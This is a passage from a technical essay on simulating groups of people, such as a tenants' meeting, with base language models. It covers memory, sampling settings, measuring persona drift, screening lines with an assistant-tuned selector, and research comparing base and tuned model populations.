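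### Memory that a base model can continue

Smallville's memory stream can work with a base model after some changes. Recency scores require only a clock, and relevance scores require only an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The importance ratings have to come from an assistant-tuned model or be dropped.

The retrieved memories also need a form that belongs in the document. A list headed "Relevant memories" is rare outside AI software, but people do keep notebooks. Oduya's private document for the December meeting could begin like this, after his interview:

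```
FEMI ODUYA - NOTEBOOK

Nov 14. Tenants' meeting, went on till nine. I said I'd call
the city about the boiler. Don't know why I said that.
Nov 20. Called. On hold 40 min, gave up.
Dec 3. Heat back on in the kitchen only. Joyce says hers is
still dead.

HOLLIS COURT TENANTS' ASSOCIATION
Transcript of general meeting, Tuesday, December 12, 2017
```

The notebook accounts for the missing month, reminds him of his promise and keeps text in his voice near the line the model will complete. The public equivalent is a "previously" note, like the minutes a chair reads out from the last meeting. Splitting a winter into dated meetings also keeps each document about as long as a real one. Kang and colleagues are exploring simulated daily diaries as a way to model how people change, but they have not reported results.

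The base model can write the entries by continuing "Nov 14." after the transcript. These will sound like Oduya but may record things that never happened. Entries written by an assistant-tuned model will probably be more accurate but sound like an assistant. One compromise is to have the base model write several versions of each entry and use the assistant-tuned model only to check them against the transcript.

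Summaries can also preserve drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied how the assistant persona drifts during long coding sessions and found that replacing the history with a summary did not reliably reset it. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens shifted all 23 models back toward their usual manner. For Oduya, quoting a few of his best early lines word for word may work better than a good summary of them.

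The program should keep its own record of facts and promises, so that they don't depend on any agent's diary. *Classic AI as Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (Gershman, 2026) describes simulated restaurant negotiations in which the agents discuss terms indefinitely and never order, eat, pay or leave. It proposes keeping a record, outside the transcript, of what has happened, who owes what and what would count as an ending. The evidence is a small set of qualitative tests, but the idea suits base models well, and the program can store the record alongside the heating fund's balance. *E2SIM* (2026) found that a model given its full history and told to avoid earlier mistakes still repeated itself and lost continuity. It also proposes an explicit record, in this case of each character's goals, plans and knowledge.

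### Sampling, penalties and restarts

Always choosing the most likely token makes loops much worse. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that repetition reinforces itself strongly under this rule and much less under random sampling. This is another reason to leave the temperature at 1.

Raising the temperature to get the model out of a loop is risky. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested truncation rules, which remove unlikely tokens before each draw. The common top-p rule keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share, such as 90%. It kept a median of 2 tokens per step at a temperature of 1 and about 90,000 at a temperature of 2, where the text was incoherent from the first paragraph. The top-nσ rule, which keeps tokens whose raw scores are within a fixed number of standard deviations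 of the highest, kept the same tokens at any temperature.

All of these models were assistant-tuned, and their predictions are usually more concentrated than a base model's. The results also show that sampling is a limited remedy. When Roush and colleagues disabled the end marker and forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens of fiction at a temperature of 1, quality scores fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5 under every truncation rule, though forcing finished stories to continue may account for part of the decline. Tight truncation has another drawback for simulating people, because the unlikely tokens it removes include the odd remarks that make one tenant different from another.

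A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. In a transcript, this penalizes "heat", "boiler", everyone's name and the line breaks between speakers, all of which have to recur, so the tenants may start calling the boiler "the apparatus". It is better to penalize only long repeated sequences, such as eight tokens in a row, and to exempt the speaker labels. Even then, the penalty may prevent Abbott from making the same complaint three times, as real tenants in cold apartments do.

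A gentler way to interrupt repetition is to add something new to the scene, such as a knock at the door or the next item on the agenda. If repetition is partly a response to uncertainty, the new event gives the model something else to predict. Researchers should schedule these events in advance so that they don't end up using them to steer the meeting whenever it goes badly.

When a loop starts anyway, the program can return to a saved copy of the run. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) found that loops often depend on a few tokens near their onset, and that correcting two of them could prevent the loop. The program should therefore go back to just before the repetition began, because the lines just before the loop became obvious already contain the repeated phrase. A reasonable trigger is Maiti and colleagues' detector, which looks for several consecutive outputs with nearly the same meaning. If the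 program saves every ten turns and a fault occurs every 50, each restart loses about five turns plus those generated before the fault was noticed, or a little over 10% extra computation.

Restarts also change the sample. If heated meetings loop more often than calm ones, restarting removes heated meetings from the results. Researchers should report how many restarts each condition needed.

### Measuring drift

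The most direct measure is to ask an agent the same questions at intervals. *SPASM* (2026) asks about concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation starts and again at set turns, then computes the embedding distance between each later answer and the original. The program should ask the questions in a copy of the document, because an interview in the middle of the meeting would become part of Oduya's experience.

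Measuring character drift in a base model requires an extra control. Each answer is sampled at random, so two answers from the same agent will differ even at turn 0, and a distance of 0.3 between answers at turn 0 and turn 100 doesn't by itself show drift. The researcher should draw perhaps 20 answers at each point and check whether the turn 0 answers are further from the turn 100 answers than they are from each other.

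Interviews can also miss drift. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models kept describing their persona correctly when asked, while their behavior in conversation moved away from it. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) therefore checks whether the traits an agent reports match how it acts. If Oduya says he hates confrontation and then shouts at the landlord, he fails that test, even if his interview answers stay consistent.

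Another approach is to train a classifier to recognize speakers by style. Merrill and Srivastava did this for simulated public meetings and compared the first and last tenths of each run. With a Llama model that they had fine-tuned on real transcripts, the classifier attributed 30% of lines to the right speaker, and this changed by only 3 percentage points over the run. Without fine-tuning, it attributed 18% correctly, and this changed by 1 point. The agents without fine-tuning changed less only because their styles were less distinct to begin with. Merrill and Srivastava call the model behind these agents "pretrained" but gave it system prompts, so it may have been assistant-tuned.

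A researcher can tell drift from merging by tracking two distances. Let W be the average distance between an agent's early and late lines, and let B be the average distance between different agents' lines at the same stage. If W rises while B stays the same, the agents are drifting but remain distinct. If B falls, they are merging. Chen and colleagues found merging in simulated users of a video platform, whose behavior overlapped heavily where real users were clearly separate.

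The lines should be about the same subject, or the comparison will mostly measure the topic being discussed. Ko and Geiping handled this by subtracting each topic's average embedding before comparing speakers.

### The pull toward the assistant

Assistant-tuned models playing a character typically drift toward how they behave with no persona. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven such models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and a vampire, for more than 100 rounds. At ten points they gave each model a personality questionnaire and other tests. Over the conversation, the characters' traits moved away from their correct values and toward those of the same model with no persona. The effect was stronger when the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe, than when the user interviewed the character. Every conversation fit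 within the model's context window, so lost text did not cause the drift.

Information about the persona may remain after this happens. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) distinguishes between a conversation that represents an identity and a model that speaks as that identity. For example, an assistant-tuned model playing Oduya could recall his daughter's asthma accurately but discuss it as a helpful stranger would.

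The topic of a conversation can also move an assistant-tuned model toward or away from its assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models with no assigned character stayed close to that persona in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

A base model has no default speaker to return to. On the mixture account, its agents should drift toward whoever would most plausibly be speaking given the recent text, which would be an average tenant in a tenants' meeting or an average poster in a forum. This would still spoil a simulation, but unlike assistant drift, it would make Oduya more ordinary rather than more helpful. Researchers could test this by running the protocol from Luz de Araujo and colleagues on matched base and assistant-tuned models, if they rewrote the questionnaire as part of the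 transcript.

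## Screening base-model output with an assistant-tuned model

Stop sequences and patterns can keep new speaker labels and web markup out of the transcript. An assistant-tuned model can usually detect problems that these methods miss, such as a plausible newspaper paragraph about Hollis Court, or a line in which Oduya, who has a daughter, says he never had children.

The program can use an assistant-tuned model to screen the base model's dialogue in two ways. In rejection, the tuned model checks each line for faults, and the base model writes another if the line fails. In tandem selection, the base model writes several versions of a line, and the tuned model, called the selector, picks one. The tuned model never writes or edits dialogue, because that would bring back the assistant's voice.

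### Rejecting a line or picking the best one

In 2025, Kang and colleagues used a tuned model to reject faulty answers in their interview backstories. Their base models sometimes ended an answer with HTML, or with a credit for hurdy-gurdy sounds from an audio website. In the earlier Anthology study, people had to find and remove such text by hand. The tuned model rejected an answer only if it contradicted an earlier fact, repeated the question, reversed the roles of interviewer and narrator, or contained code, metadata or other people's comments. Narrators could otherwise express any opinion. Kang calls this a minimal form of tandem modeling.

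In their September 2026 paper, Kang and colleagues describe the full version. Given the conversation so far, c, the base model independently draws N candidate utterances, u₁ … u_N, from p(u | c). The output is

û = the uᵢ with the highest s(uᵢ, c)

where s is the selector's score for how well a candidate fits the conversation. The selector has to return its choice word for word. *Simulated Chats for Building Dialog Systems* (2020) had already split a simulated user into a response generator and a response selector.

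Suppose Reyes asks who will call the city about the boiler, and the base model writes four candidates for Oduya:

1. "Oduya, 34, is one of a growing number of renters turning to the courts."
2. "Joyce called already. Twice. What's a third one gonna do?"
3. "I'm off Thursday. I can call."
4. "Why's it never Hollis who has to call anybody?"

In rejection, the assistant-tuned model checks the candidates in order, discards the newspaper sentence and accepts the remark about Joyce. If it is asked to select the best reply instead, it will probably choose the offer to call, because that reply answers the question and moves the meeting along.

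Kang and colleagues tried both approaches, calling them tandem models. In their "User Agent" version, the selector first writes a plan of what the speaker believes, wants and intends, then scores the candidates against it. In "Critique Only", it marks each candidate pass or fail on a list of criteria and takes the first that passes them all, which amounts to rejection sampling with at most N tries.

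In one published example, a player in a Reddit thread about a video game asks why people hate those who play the pyro, a character with a flamethrower. Another user suggests switching characters if the game gets frustrating. The base version of Mistral Small wrote candidate replies, and Qwen3-14B, a tuned reasoning model, selected one that begins "well i started from pyro and i just love spamming buttons". The reply keeps the player's lower case and loose grammar. It also gives the pyro a rocket launcher, which the character can't carry in the game. Qwen3-14B either didn't detect this error or judged it to be one a player might make.

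The "Critique Only" prompt forbids the selector from rejecting every candidate, which is risky in a long simulation. If the transcript has already turned into HTML and 90% of candidates are faulty, all eight will be faulty 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the selector will have to add one of them to the transcript. It is safer to let the selector answer "none" and have the program draw new candidates or return to a saved copy of the run. The selector should also return a candidate's number instead of copying its text, so that it can't change the wording, and the program should keep the selector's reasoning out of every agent's document.

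### What the tests measured

Kang and colleagues tested tandem models on single replies in existing conversations, not on whole simulated societies. They used Reddit threads, two collections of people's chats with AI assistants (WildChat and LMSYS), and two collections of conversations between people who had to book travel services (MultiWOZ) or plan a trip (DialOp).

The table compares the Mistral Small base model alone with the same model plus the Qwen selector. MAUVE measures how closely the range of things said in a set of model replies matches the range in a set of human replies. A score of 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable. The Vendi score estimates the number of meaningfully different replies among eight replies to the same conversation.

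| Conversations | MAUVE, base alone | MAUVE, tandem | Vendi, base alone | Vendi, tandem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.966 | 0.934 | 6.20 | 5.44 |
| WildChat | 0.966 | 0.967 | 5.98 | 5.06 |
| LMSYS | 0.950 | 0.942 | 6.21 | 5.27 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.674 | 0.866 | 5.07 | 3.95 |
| DialOp | 0.594 | 0.567 | 6.42 | 5.79 |

Selection did little harm to MAUVE scores and raised the MultiWOZ score considerably. That gain may not be reliable, because selection lowered the MultiWOZ score from 0.712 to 0.403 when the base version of Qwen3-14B generated the candidates instead.

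Kang and colleagues describe the tandem's diversity as near that of the base model, which somewhat overstates it. The tandem's Vendi score was 10% to 22% lower than the base model's. On WildChat and LMSYS, it was also lower than that of Mistral Small's assistant-tuned version, which scored 5.54 and 5.34. The tandem's output was still far more varied than what the selector wrote alone, which scored between 2.3 and 3.3 across the five collections.

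The tandem did best on dialogue acts, which are labels for what a turn does, such as informing, requesting or thanking. Kang and colleagues compared how often each sequence of acts occurred in human and simulated MultiWOZ conversations, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, where 0 means identical frequencies. For sequences of three turns, the tandem scored 0.280, better than the Mistral base model alone (0.330) or the Qwen selector writing its own replies (0.389, the worst result for a reasoning model). However, only one turn in each sequence was simulated, and the other two came from the real conversation. The program that labeled the simulated turns also makes mistakes, and it matched the reference labels exactly on only 88.6% of human turns.

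As a control, Kang and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write the candidates as well as select among them. On all three collections where they tried this, both MAUVE and the Vendi score were lower than when the model wrote only one reply. On MultiWOZ, MAUVE fell from 0.510 to 0.096. Selection can't add variety that the candidates lack, and it may remove some of what they have.

### The assistant's taste

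One objection to tandem models is that the selector can reintroduce the assistant's preferences even if it writes none of the text. Studies of models as judges give this objection some support. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers found human-written and AI-written stories largely indistinguishable in quality, but a model judge strongly favored the AI-written ones. It gave all of them perfect scores on several measures, including originality, although nothing in the text identified the author.

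Tuned models are also biased toward tidy formatting. In a small test of 30 text pairs, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five model judges chose the version with markdown, such as headings and bullet points, 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did.

Using a selector from a different company probably won't help much. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models prefer generated summaries to human ones even when a different, smaller model wrote the generated ones. The preference was stronger when the generated and human summaries shared less wording. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no extra preference among models for their own output over other models' output.

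These studies mostly compare human text with AI text or plain text with formatted text, while a tandem selector chooses among lines from a single base model. But some of the speakers a base model produces are polite, organized and constructive, and a selector with an assistant's preferences would choose their lines more often. Suppose the base model has Oduya offer to call the city in 25% of draws. If the selector picks such an offer whenever one appears, Oduya will make the offer 90% of the time when there are eight candidates (1 − 0.75⁸). Selection would make Oduya an unusually helpful tenant of Hollis Court, even though every word came from the base model.

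*Blind to the Human Touch* also found that larger models tended to prefer the last option shown and smaller models the first. This common bias does no harm here because the candidates in a tandem are independent draws in no particular order. A selector that always took the last one would still return an ordinary base-model line.

### How far screening shifts the output

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence can measure the size of the shift. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a line's new probability to its old one, averaged over the lines the screened system produces. The unit is the nat.

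Rejection is the simpler case. If a fraction *a* of lines passes, each passing line becomes 1/*a* times as likely as before, so the divergence is log(1/*a*). At 80% acceptance, this is log 1.25, or 0.22 nats. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is the smallest divergence possible for any system whose output always meets the criterion.

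Rejecting whole lines is also better than forbidding particular tokens. Suppose half of Oduya's lines start with "Look" and half with "Click", and 90% of the "Click" lines continue with an HTML tag. If the program only forbids the "<" that opens a tag, half of his lines will still start with "Click" but continue some other way. If it rejects the lines that contain tags, only 9% of the remaining lines start with "Click". Kim and colleagues likewise point out that removing a banned word from the model's choices at each step guarantees that the word never appears but distorts everything else.

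For selection, imagine ranking all possible lines by the selector's score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of N draws falls at position v with density N·v^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

log N − (N − 1)/N

For eight candidates, the formula gives 2.08 − 0.875, or 1.20 nats. This is an upper limit, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. It is nearly exact when each possible line is very improbable, as with long speeches. When there are only two equally likely answers, as in a close vote, the shift can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many candidates the program draws.

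The shifts add up over a run because a transcript's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its turns. Beirami and colleagues prove that the upper limit for repeated selection also grows in proportion to the number of selections.

| Screening rule | Nats per turn | Nats over 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Reject 1% of lines | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Reject 5% of lines | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Reject 20% of lines | 0.22 | 6.7 |
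| Reject 70% of lines | 1.20 | 36.1 |
| Best of 2 | up to 0.19 | up to 5.8 |
| Best of 8 | up to 1.20 | up to 36.1 |

At 80% acceptance, a 30-turn meeting that passes is about 800 times as likely as it was without screening (1.25³⁰). When the screener picks the best of eight lines at each turn, the typical factor can reach about 5 × 10¹⁵. The table also shows that rejection shifts the output just as much as picking the best of eight if the criteria are so strict that only 30% of lines pass.

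KL divergence doesn't show whether a change is an improvement. Removing web markup makes a simulated meeting more realistic, and selection brought the dialogue acts in MultiWOZ closer to human ones. But the larger the shift, the more the selector's preferences can affect the results.

Researchers can estimate how far rejection shifts the output during a run by counting attempts. If a line passes on attempt M, Beirami and colleagues' estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the first attempt passes. Averaging this over many turns gives the divergence per turn, even if the acceptance rate isn't known in advance. At 80% acceptance, rejection also needs only 1.25 draws per turn on average, while best-of-eight sampling always needs eight.

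### Narrow questions and human faults

Asking the tuned model a narrower question is the best reply to the objection about taste. The answer to "Is this still a line of dialogue from this meeting?" depends little on taste, and most lines will pass. If asked "Which line is best?", the model is more likely to apply its own idea of a good contribution. Kang and colleagues' rules for backstories are narrow, but the planning step in their "User Agent" version is not, because an assistant decides what the speaker wants before reading the base model's output.

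Asking which line sounds most human is also a poor way to screen output. Kang and colleagues discuss a Turing test in which judges who compared a GPT model with a real person took the model for the human 70% of the time. They argue that a system built to pass such a test does best by always giving the most human-sounding reply, whereas real people give varied replies, some of which sound odd. They suggest training a classifier to compare whole sets of real and simulated replies instead, since a lack of variety would then reveal the simulation.

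Even a narrow criterion can remove output that belongs in the simulation. People contradict themselves, so Kowalczyk may say that the heat came on Sunday and later insist it was Saturday. Rejecting contradictions improved survey results for the interview backstories, but a life story told to an interviewer should probably be more consistent than an argument in a laundry room. A sensible compromise is to reject only output that contradicts the fixed facts in a tenant's file, such as whether he has a daughter, and to leave memories and opinions alone. The consistency filtering in the partisan money games, which removed implausible responses, carried a similar risk.

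Keeping mistakes in the output is even more important, because base models already make fewer than real people do, and a selector that prefers correct statements widens the gap. One proposal is to estimate how likely the simulated person is to know a given fact and accept the reply with that probability. The same approach could be extended to wrong beliefs and bad arguments.

Screening can easily remove most of the hostility from a simulation without anyone noticing. Suppose 5% of the base model's lines are hostile, so about 79% of 30-turn meetings contain at least one. If the tuned model rejects nine out of ten hostile lines and nothing else, only about 15% of meetings will contain one. The overall acceptance rate is still 95.5%, and the output distribution shifts by less than 0.05 nats per turn. The real effect is probably larger, because one hostile line tends to provoke others, and blocking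 the first can prevent a quarrel.

Researchers should save every rejected line with the reason for rejecting it, have a person read a sample, and compare rejection rates between characters. If the tuned model rejects 2% of Reyes's lines and 20% of Abbott's, it is probably rejecting lines because of Abbott's personality. Running some meetings with only mechanical checks would show how much the tuned model changes the outcome.

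### Harmful output

Base models can produce insults, threats, slurs and bad advice, which assistant tuning is meant to reduce. Kang and colleagues argue that a realistic simulation may need some of this output. A study of online moderation, for example, needs members who break the rules, because every moderation policy will appear to work if the selector has already removed the abuse.

In most current uses, the output goes to a researcher or another model, not the public. Kang and colleagues recommend applying the usual protections for human-written content when people and simulated members share a community, and the supervising model can also filter out harmful content or enforce the community's standards.

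If only researchers read the transcripts, the filter can apply just to the copy that annotators see. The program can leave a threat in the agents' documents, so that the other tenants react to it, and hide it in the annotators' copy until they choose to open it. Annotators should know beforehand what kind of material to expect.

A live community with human members needs a filter that screens comments before they are posted. The agents should see the same page as the people, or an agent may reply angrily to an insult that the human members can't see. When the filter blocks a comment, the program can replace it with "[Comment removed by moderator]", as real forums do, so that other members can react to the removal. This filter should be separate from the check for out-of-genre text and have its own log, so that researchers can tell how much hostility the base model produced and how much the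 moderation removed.

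## How base-model and assistant-tuned populations differ

Simulating a society with base models requires a carefully built transcript, a program that ends each turn and a filter for stray text. Assistant-tuned models need much less of this setup. The extra work is worthwhile only if base-model populations behave more like human ones. Most of the evidence for that compares single replies, and some compares answers to survey questions, but studies of interacting groups rarely include a base model.

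### Single replies

The broadest comparison is in Kang and colleagues' September 2026 paper. They had each model write eight versions of the next message at about 4,200 points in real conversations where a person was about to write. The base models received only the conversation and, if there was one, the person's list of goals. The tuned models also received an instruction to continue as that person. They list seven pairs of base and tuned models and give full results for six.

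One of the measures is perplexity, which shows how improbable a text is according to a model. For a message of T tokens, y₁ … y_T, that follows the context c, it is

exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If a model's distribution exactly matched that of human writers, human messages and the model's own messages would have the same perplexity on average.

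The table gives the results for Reddit threads, along with MAUVE (similarity to the whole set of human replies, at most 1) and the Vendi score (the effective number of different replies among eight).

| Model | Perplexity of human replies | Perplexity of own replies | MAUVE | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 13.2 | 19.3 | 0.965 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 23.2 | 6.9 | 0.695 | 4.76 |
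| Mistral Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.966 | 6.20 |
| Mistral Small 24B, tuned | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.900 | 5.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 14.7 | 17.9 | 0.956 | 6.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 36.8 | 2.9 | 0.414 | 4.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.967 | 6.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, tuned | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.773 | 4.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 14.5 | 23.3 | 0.957 | 6.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 129.9 | 3.8 | 0.752 | 3.46 |
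| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.955 | 6.35 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.777 | 3.33 |

The tuned models assign very high probabilities to their own text and much lower ones to what people write. Kang and colleagues describe the base models as near parity, which is a little generous, because the perplexity of a base model's own Reddit replies was 22% to 61% higher than that of the human replies. Base models therefore seem to write somewhat more erratically than people do, though replies that stray from the conversation may account for part of the gap. The gap for tuned models is usually larger and in the opposite direction, but on WildChat the tuned Llama and Mistral models also gave their own messages a higher perplexity than the human ones.

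The MAUVE scores favor base models more consistently. Across the five collections of conversations, the base model scored higher than its tuned version in 28 of 30 comparisons. On Reddit and the two collections of chats with assistants, all the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 except Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.86 and 0.82 on the assistant chats. On the two collections in which people had a task to complete, booking services or planning a trip, the base models scored only 0.46 to 0.71. Their advantage is therefore clearest in open conversation, and their simulated booking calls are still easy to tell from real ones.

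In the two exceptions among the 30 comparisons, both on the booking conversations, tuned Qwen2.5 models came slightly closer to people than their base versions did. Kang and colleagues also compared how often people and models informed, requested, thanked and so on. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B diverged from human frequencies by 0.119, compared with 0.175 for the base version. The tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B also beat their base versions on this test. Over sequences of three turns, the base version was closer in four of the six pairs, and the differences for Qwen2.5 were small. The customers in these conversations carry out a series of written goals, which is close to what assistant tuning trains a model to do.

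Base models were more varied than tuned models on the Vendi score in all 30 comparisons. The score doesn't measure realism, because each conversation has only one human reply and nobody knows how much eight people's replies would have varied. Some of the extra variety is also noise. For example, after a chatbot explained that it might or might not be ChatGPT-4, the base Mistral wrote, "How can we make you the me?", while the real user asked what version it was and the tuned Mistral asked what it could do.

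Another group, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), also studied single replies in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier built on the language model BERT to tell these replies from human ones. Guessing would be right half the time, so lower accuracy means a better imitation.

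When the prompt contained only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. The base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to detect, but the classifier was still right about 75% to 85% of the time with the best prompts Pagan and colleagues found. Adding ten of the user's own replies to the prompt lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. The description of the user made almost no difference, which fits the argument that a sample of someone's dialogue constrains a model better than a list of traits. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama was no harder to detect than the 8-billion one.

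The study's comparison of base and tuned models is a by-product and has weaknesses. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B appear in both forms, and the two Mistrals are different releases. The prompts were also written as requests for a reply, which suit base models poorly. These models might have done better with a plain thread to continue, so the study may understate their advantage.

The prompts that made replies harder to detect also made them less similar in meaning to what the real user had written, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the replies in a simulation. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Pagan and colleagues then generated 20 replies to each post and picked the one closest in meaning to the real reply, and separately the one most likely to pass as human. The two methods chose the same reply only 5% to 10% of the time, when chance alone would give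 5%. Some mismatch with the real reply is unavoidable, because another equally plausible person would have replied differently. But a simulated Abbott who sounds like a tired tenant is of little use to a study of rent strikes if she volunteers to pay for the boiler.

Much of the evidence favoring base models comes from one group, so findings from a second group matter. Most of the researchers who wrote the September 2026 paper work at the University of California, Berkeley, and an overlapping set of researchers there produced the interview backstories and the partisan money games. They wrote the prompts, chose the measures and have argued for base models throughout. Pagan and colleagues, who work in Zurich, Amsterdam, Durham and New York, had no such position to defend and reached a similar conclusion about style. Kang and colleagues also cite papers by Alex Lyman and colleagues and by Marcel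 Binz and colleagues as showing that base models are more faithful to human behavior in social science.

### How much of the sameness comes from tuning

The usual explanation for repetitive output is that assistant tuning narrows what a model writes. Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that the narrowing is already latent in the base model and that tuning only brings it out. If they are right, switching to a base model may not be enough to get a varied population.

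Fortier and colleagues first looked at when during assistant tuning a model's answers become similar. They took existing versions of two model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, from each stage of tuning and sampled 50 answers from each version to each of 100 open-ended questions. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, which uses examples of good answers, and the later stages increased the similarity only a little. Training on human preferences, which is often blamed for the similarity, therefore came too late to be the main cause.

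They then gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B a small amount of first-stage training, about a thousand examples, and asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. Thirty of the examples taught the format of a metaphor without using any of these topics, which was enough for the model to favor one image for most of them. Adding one example with the model's most common image for a topic raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic, while adding one with its sixth most common image left that image at 1% to 12%. When the added example compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river.

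Fortier and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their results don't quite support the second claim, because the model learned the implausible metaphor for time when they included it five to seven times in the training set. Real assistant tuning repeats the target tone far more often than that, so it could well introduce stylistic habits that the base model lacked.

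The test most relevant to simulation used three base models with no extra training. When the prompt was just "Here is a metaphor about time", the base Llama's images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the same prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of Llama's metaphors described time as a river, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 described it as a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. Opening the prompt with three well-known metaphors, such as life being a journey, had a similar effect without the greeting. Less conventional examples made the output moderately more varied.

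This fits the mixture account fairly well. The greeting suggests that the speaker is likely an assistant, as a list of clichés suggests someone who writes clichés. This is also another reason to choose sample lines carefully, since predictable ones could make a base model almost as repetitive as a tuned one, and a researcher comparing the two would then find little difference.

The study tested base models only on metaphors about five topics, and the models had seven or eight billion parameters. It also did not compare the models with people. Many people would call time a river or a thief too if asked for a metaphor, so the agreement may partly reflect human habit.

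### Answers to survey questions

A survey comes closer to measuring a population because it produces a distribution of answers. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) combines 20 sets of human data, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality tests, into one benchmark. A model receives a question and a description of the people who answered it, and must predict what share of them chose each option.

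The score uses the total variation distance, d, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares. If d(people, model) is the distance between the real and predicted answers, and D is the average distance in that dataset between the real answers and an even split, then

score = 100 × (1 − d(people, model) / D)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split every time averages 0. Suppose D is 0.2 and there are two yes-or-no questions. People split 80 to 20 on the first and 55 to 45 on the second. A confident model that predicts 95 to 5 for both scores 25 on the first question and −100 on the second. A cautious model that predicts 60 to 40 for both scores 0 on the first and 75 on the second.

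Hu and colleagues found this pattern in 13 pairs of base and tuned models. The tuned version scored up to 40 points higher on questions where people mostly agreed. Its advantage shrank steadily as human disagreement grew, and the base version did better above a normalized entropy of about 0.8, where 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. Base models therefore have the advantage only when opinion is fairly evenly divided, though those are often the questions worth simulating.

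They explain this by what each kind of training penalizes. Pretraining heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something people write, so the model spreads its probability widely. Reinforcement learning rewards it for high-scoring answers and doesn't penalize it for leaving out other reasonable ones. A statistical analysis of the pairs separated two effects of tuning. Tuning subtracted 1.7 points on average by narrowing the model's answers, but it added 6.5 points directly, probably because the tuned models followed the task better.

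Tuned models scored higher overall, and did so consistently among models with more than 10 billion parameters. Among smaller models, the base versions often did better. The tuned Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6 and its base version 13.3. The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, while the best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9.

This is the strongest quantitative evidence against using base models, but it measures a different skill from the one an agent needs. Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from their token probabilities. They asked the tuned models to state percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for another, because this worked much better than reading their token probabilities. A tuned model can therefore be good at estimating how a group's answers are distributed but poor at reproducing that distribution when it answers as each member. For example,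 it may correctly estimate that 60% of tenants would withhold rent, but vote the same way nearly every time when asked to vote as one tenant after another.

A program could ask a tuned model what percentage of tenants would vote each way, draw each tenant's vote from those percentages, and write the result into the transcript, while the base model writes the dialogue. This would work for votes and purchases, which have a short list of options, but not for conversation.

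Even the best tuned models also often did worse than guessing an even split of answers on questions about unattractive traits, such as manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, and on ratings of jokes. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training is responsible. The five best models, all tuned, scored 1 to 5 points lower when they predicted the answers of a particular group instead of the general population, and the drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they were. Each question was asked on its own, so the benchmark doesn't measure how opinions change when people talk.

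### Groups that interact

Bian and colleagues give the clearest description of what goes wrong in a simulated group. They had agents take turns in chatrooms, using eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and compared the results with two collections of human conversations. They don't specify whether their Llama models were base or tuned, but the agents worked from instructions, so all eight models were probably tuned.

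The simulated chats were more positive than the human ones and contained fewer words of disagreement or negation. Consecutive messages were more alike in meaning, increasingly so as the conversation went on. Topics from the first few messages also lasted longer. In one example, someone mentions a park at the start, and the agents keep returning to picnics and relaxing there. Bian and colleagues call the result a "Utopian illusion". In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, the chats became steadily more cheerful as group size increased from five to 32, the largest tested.

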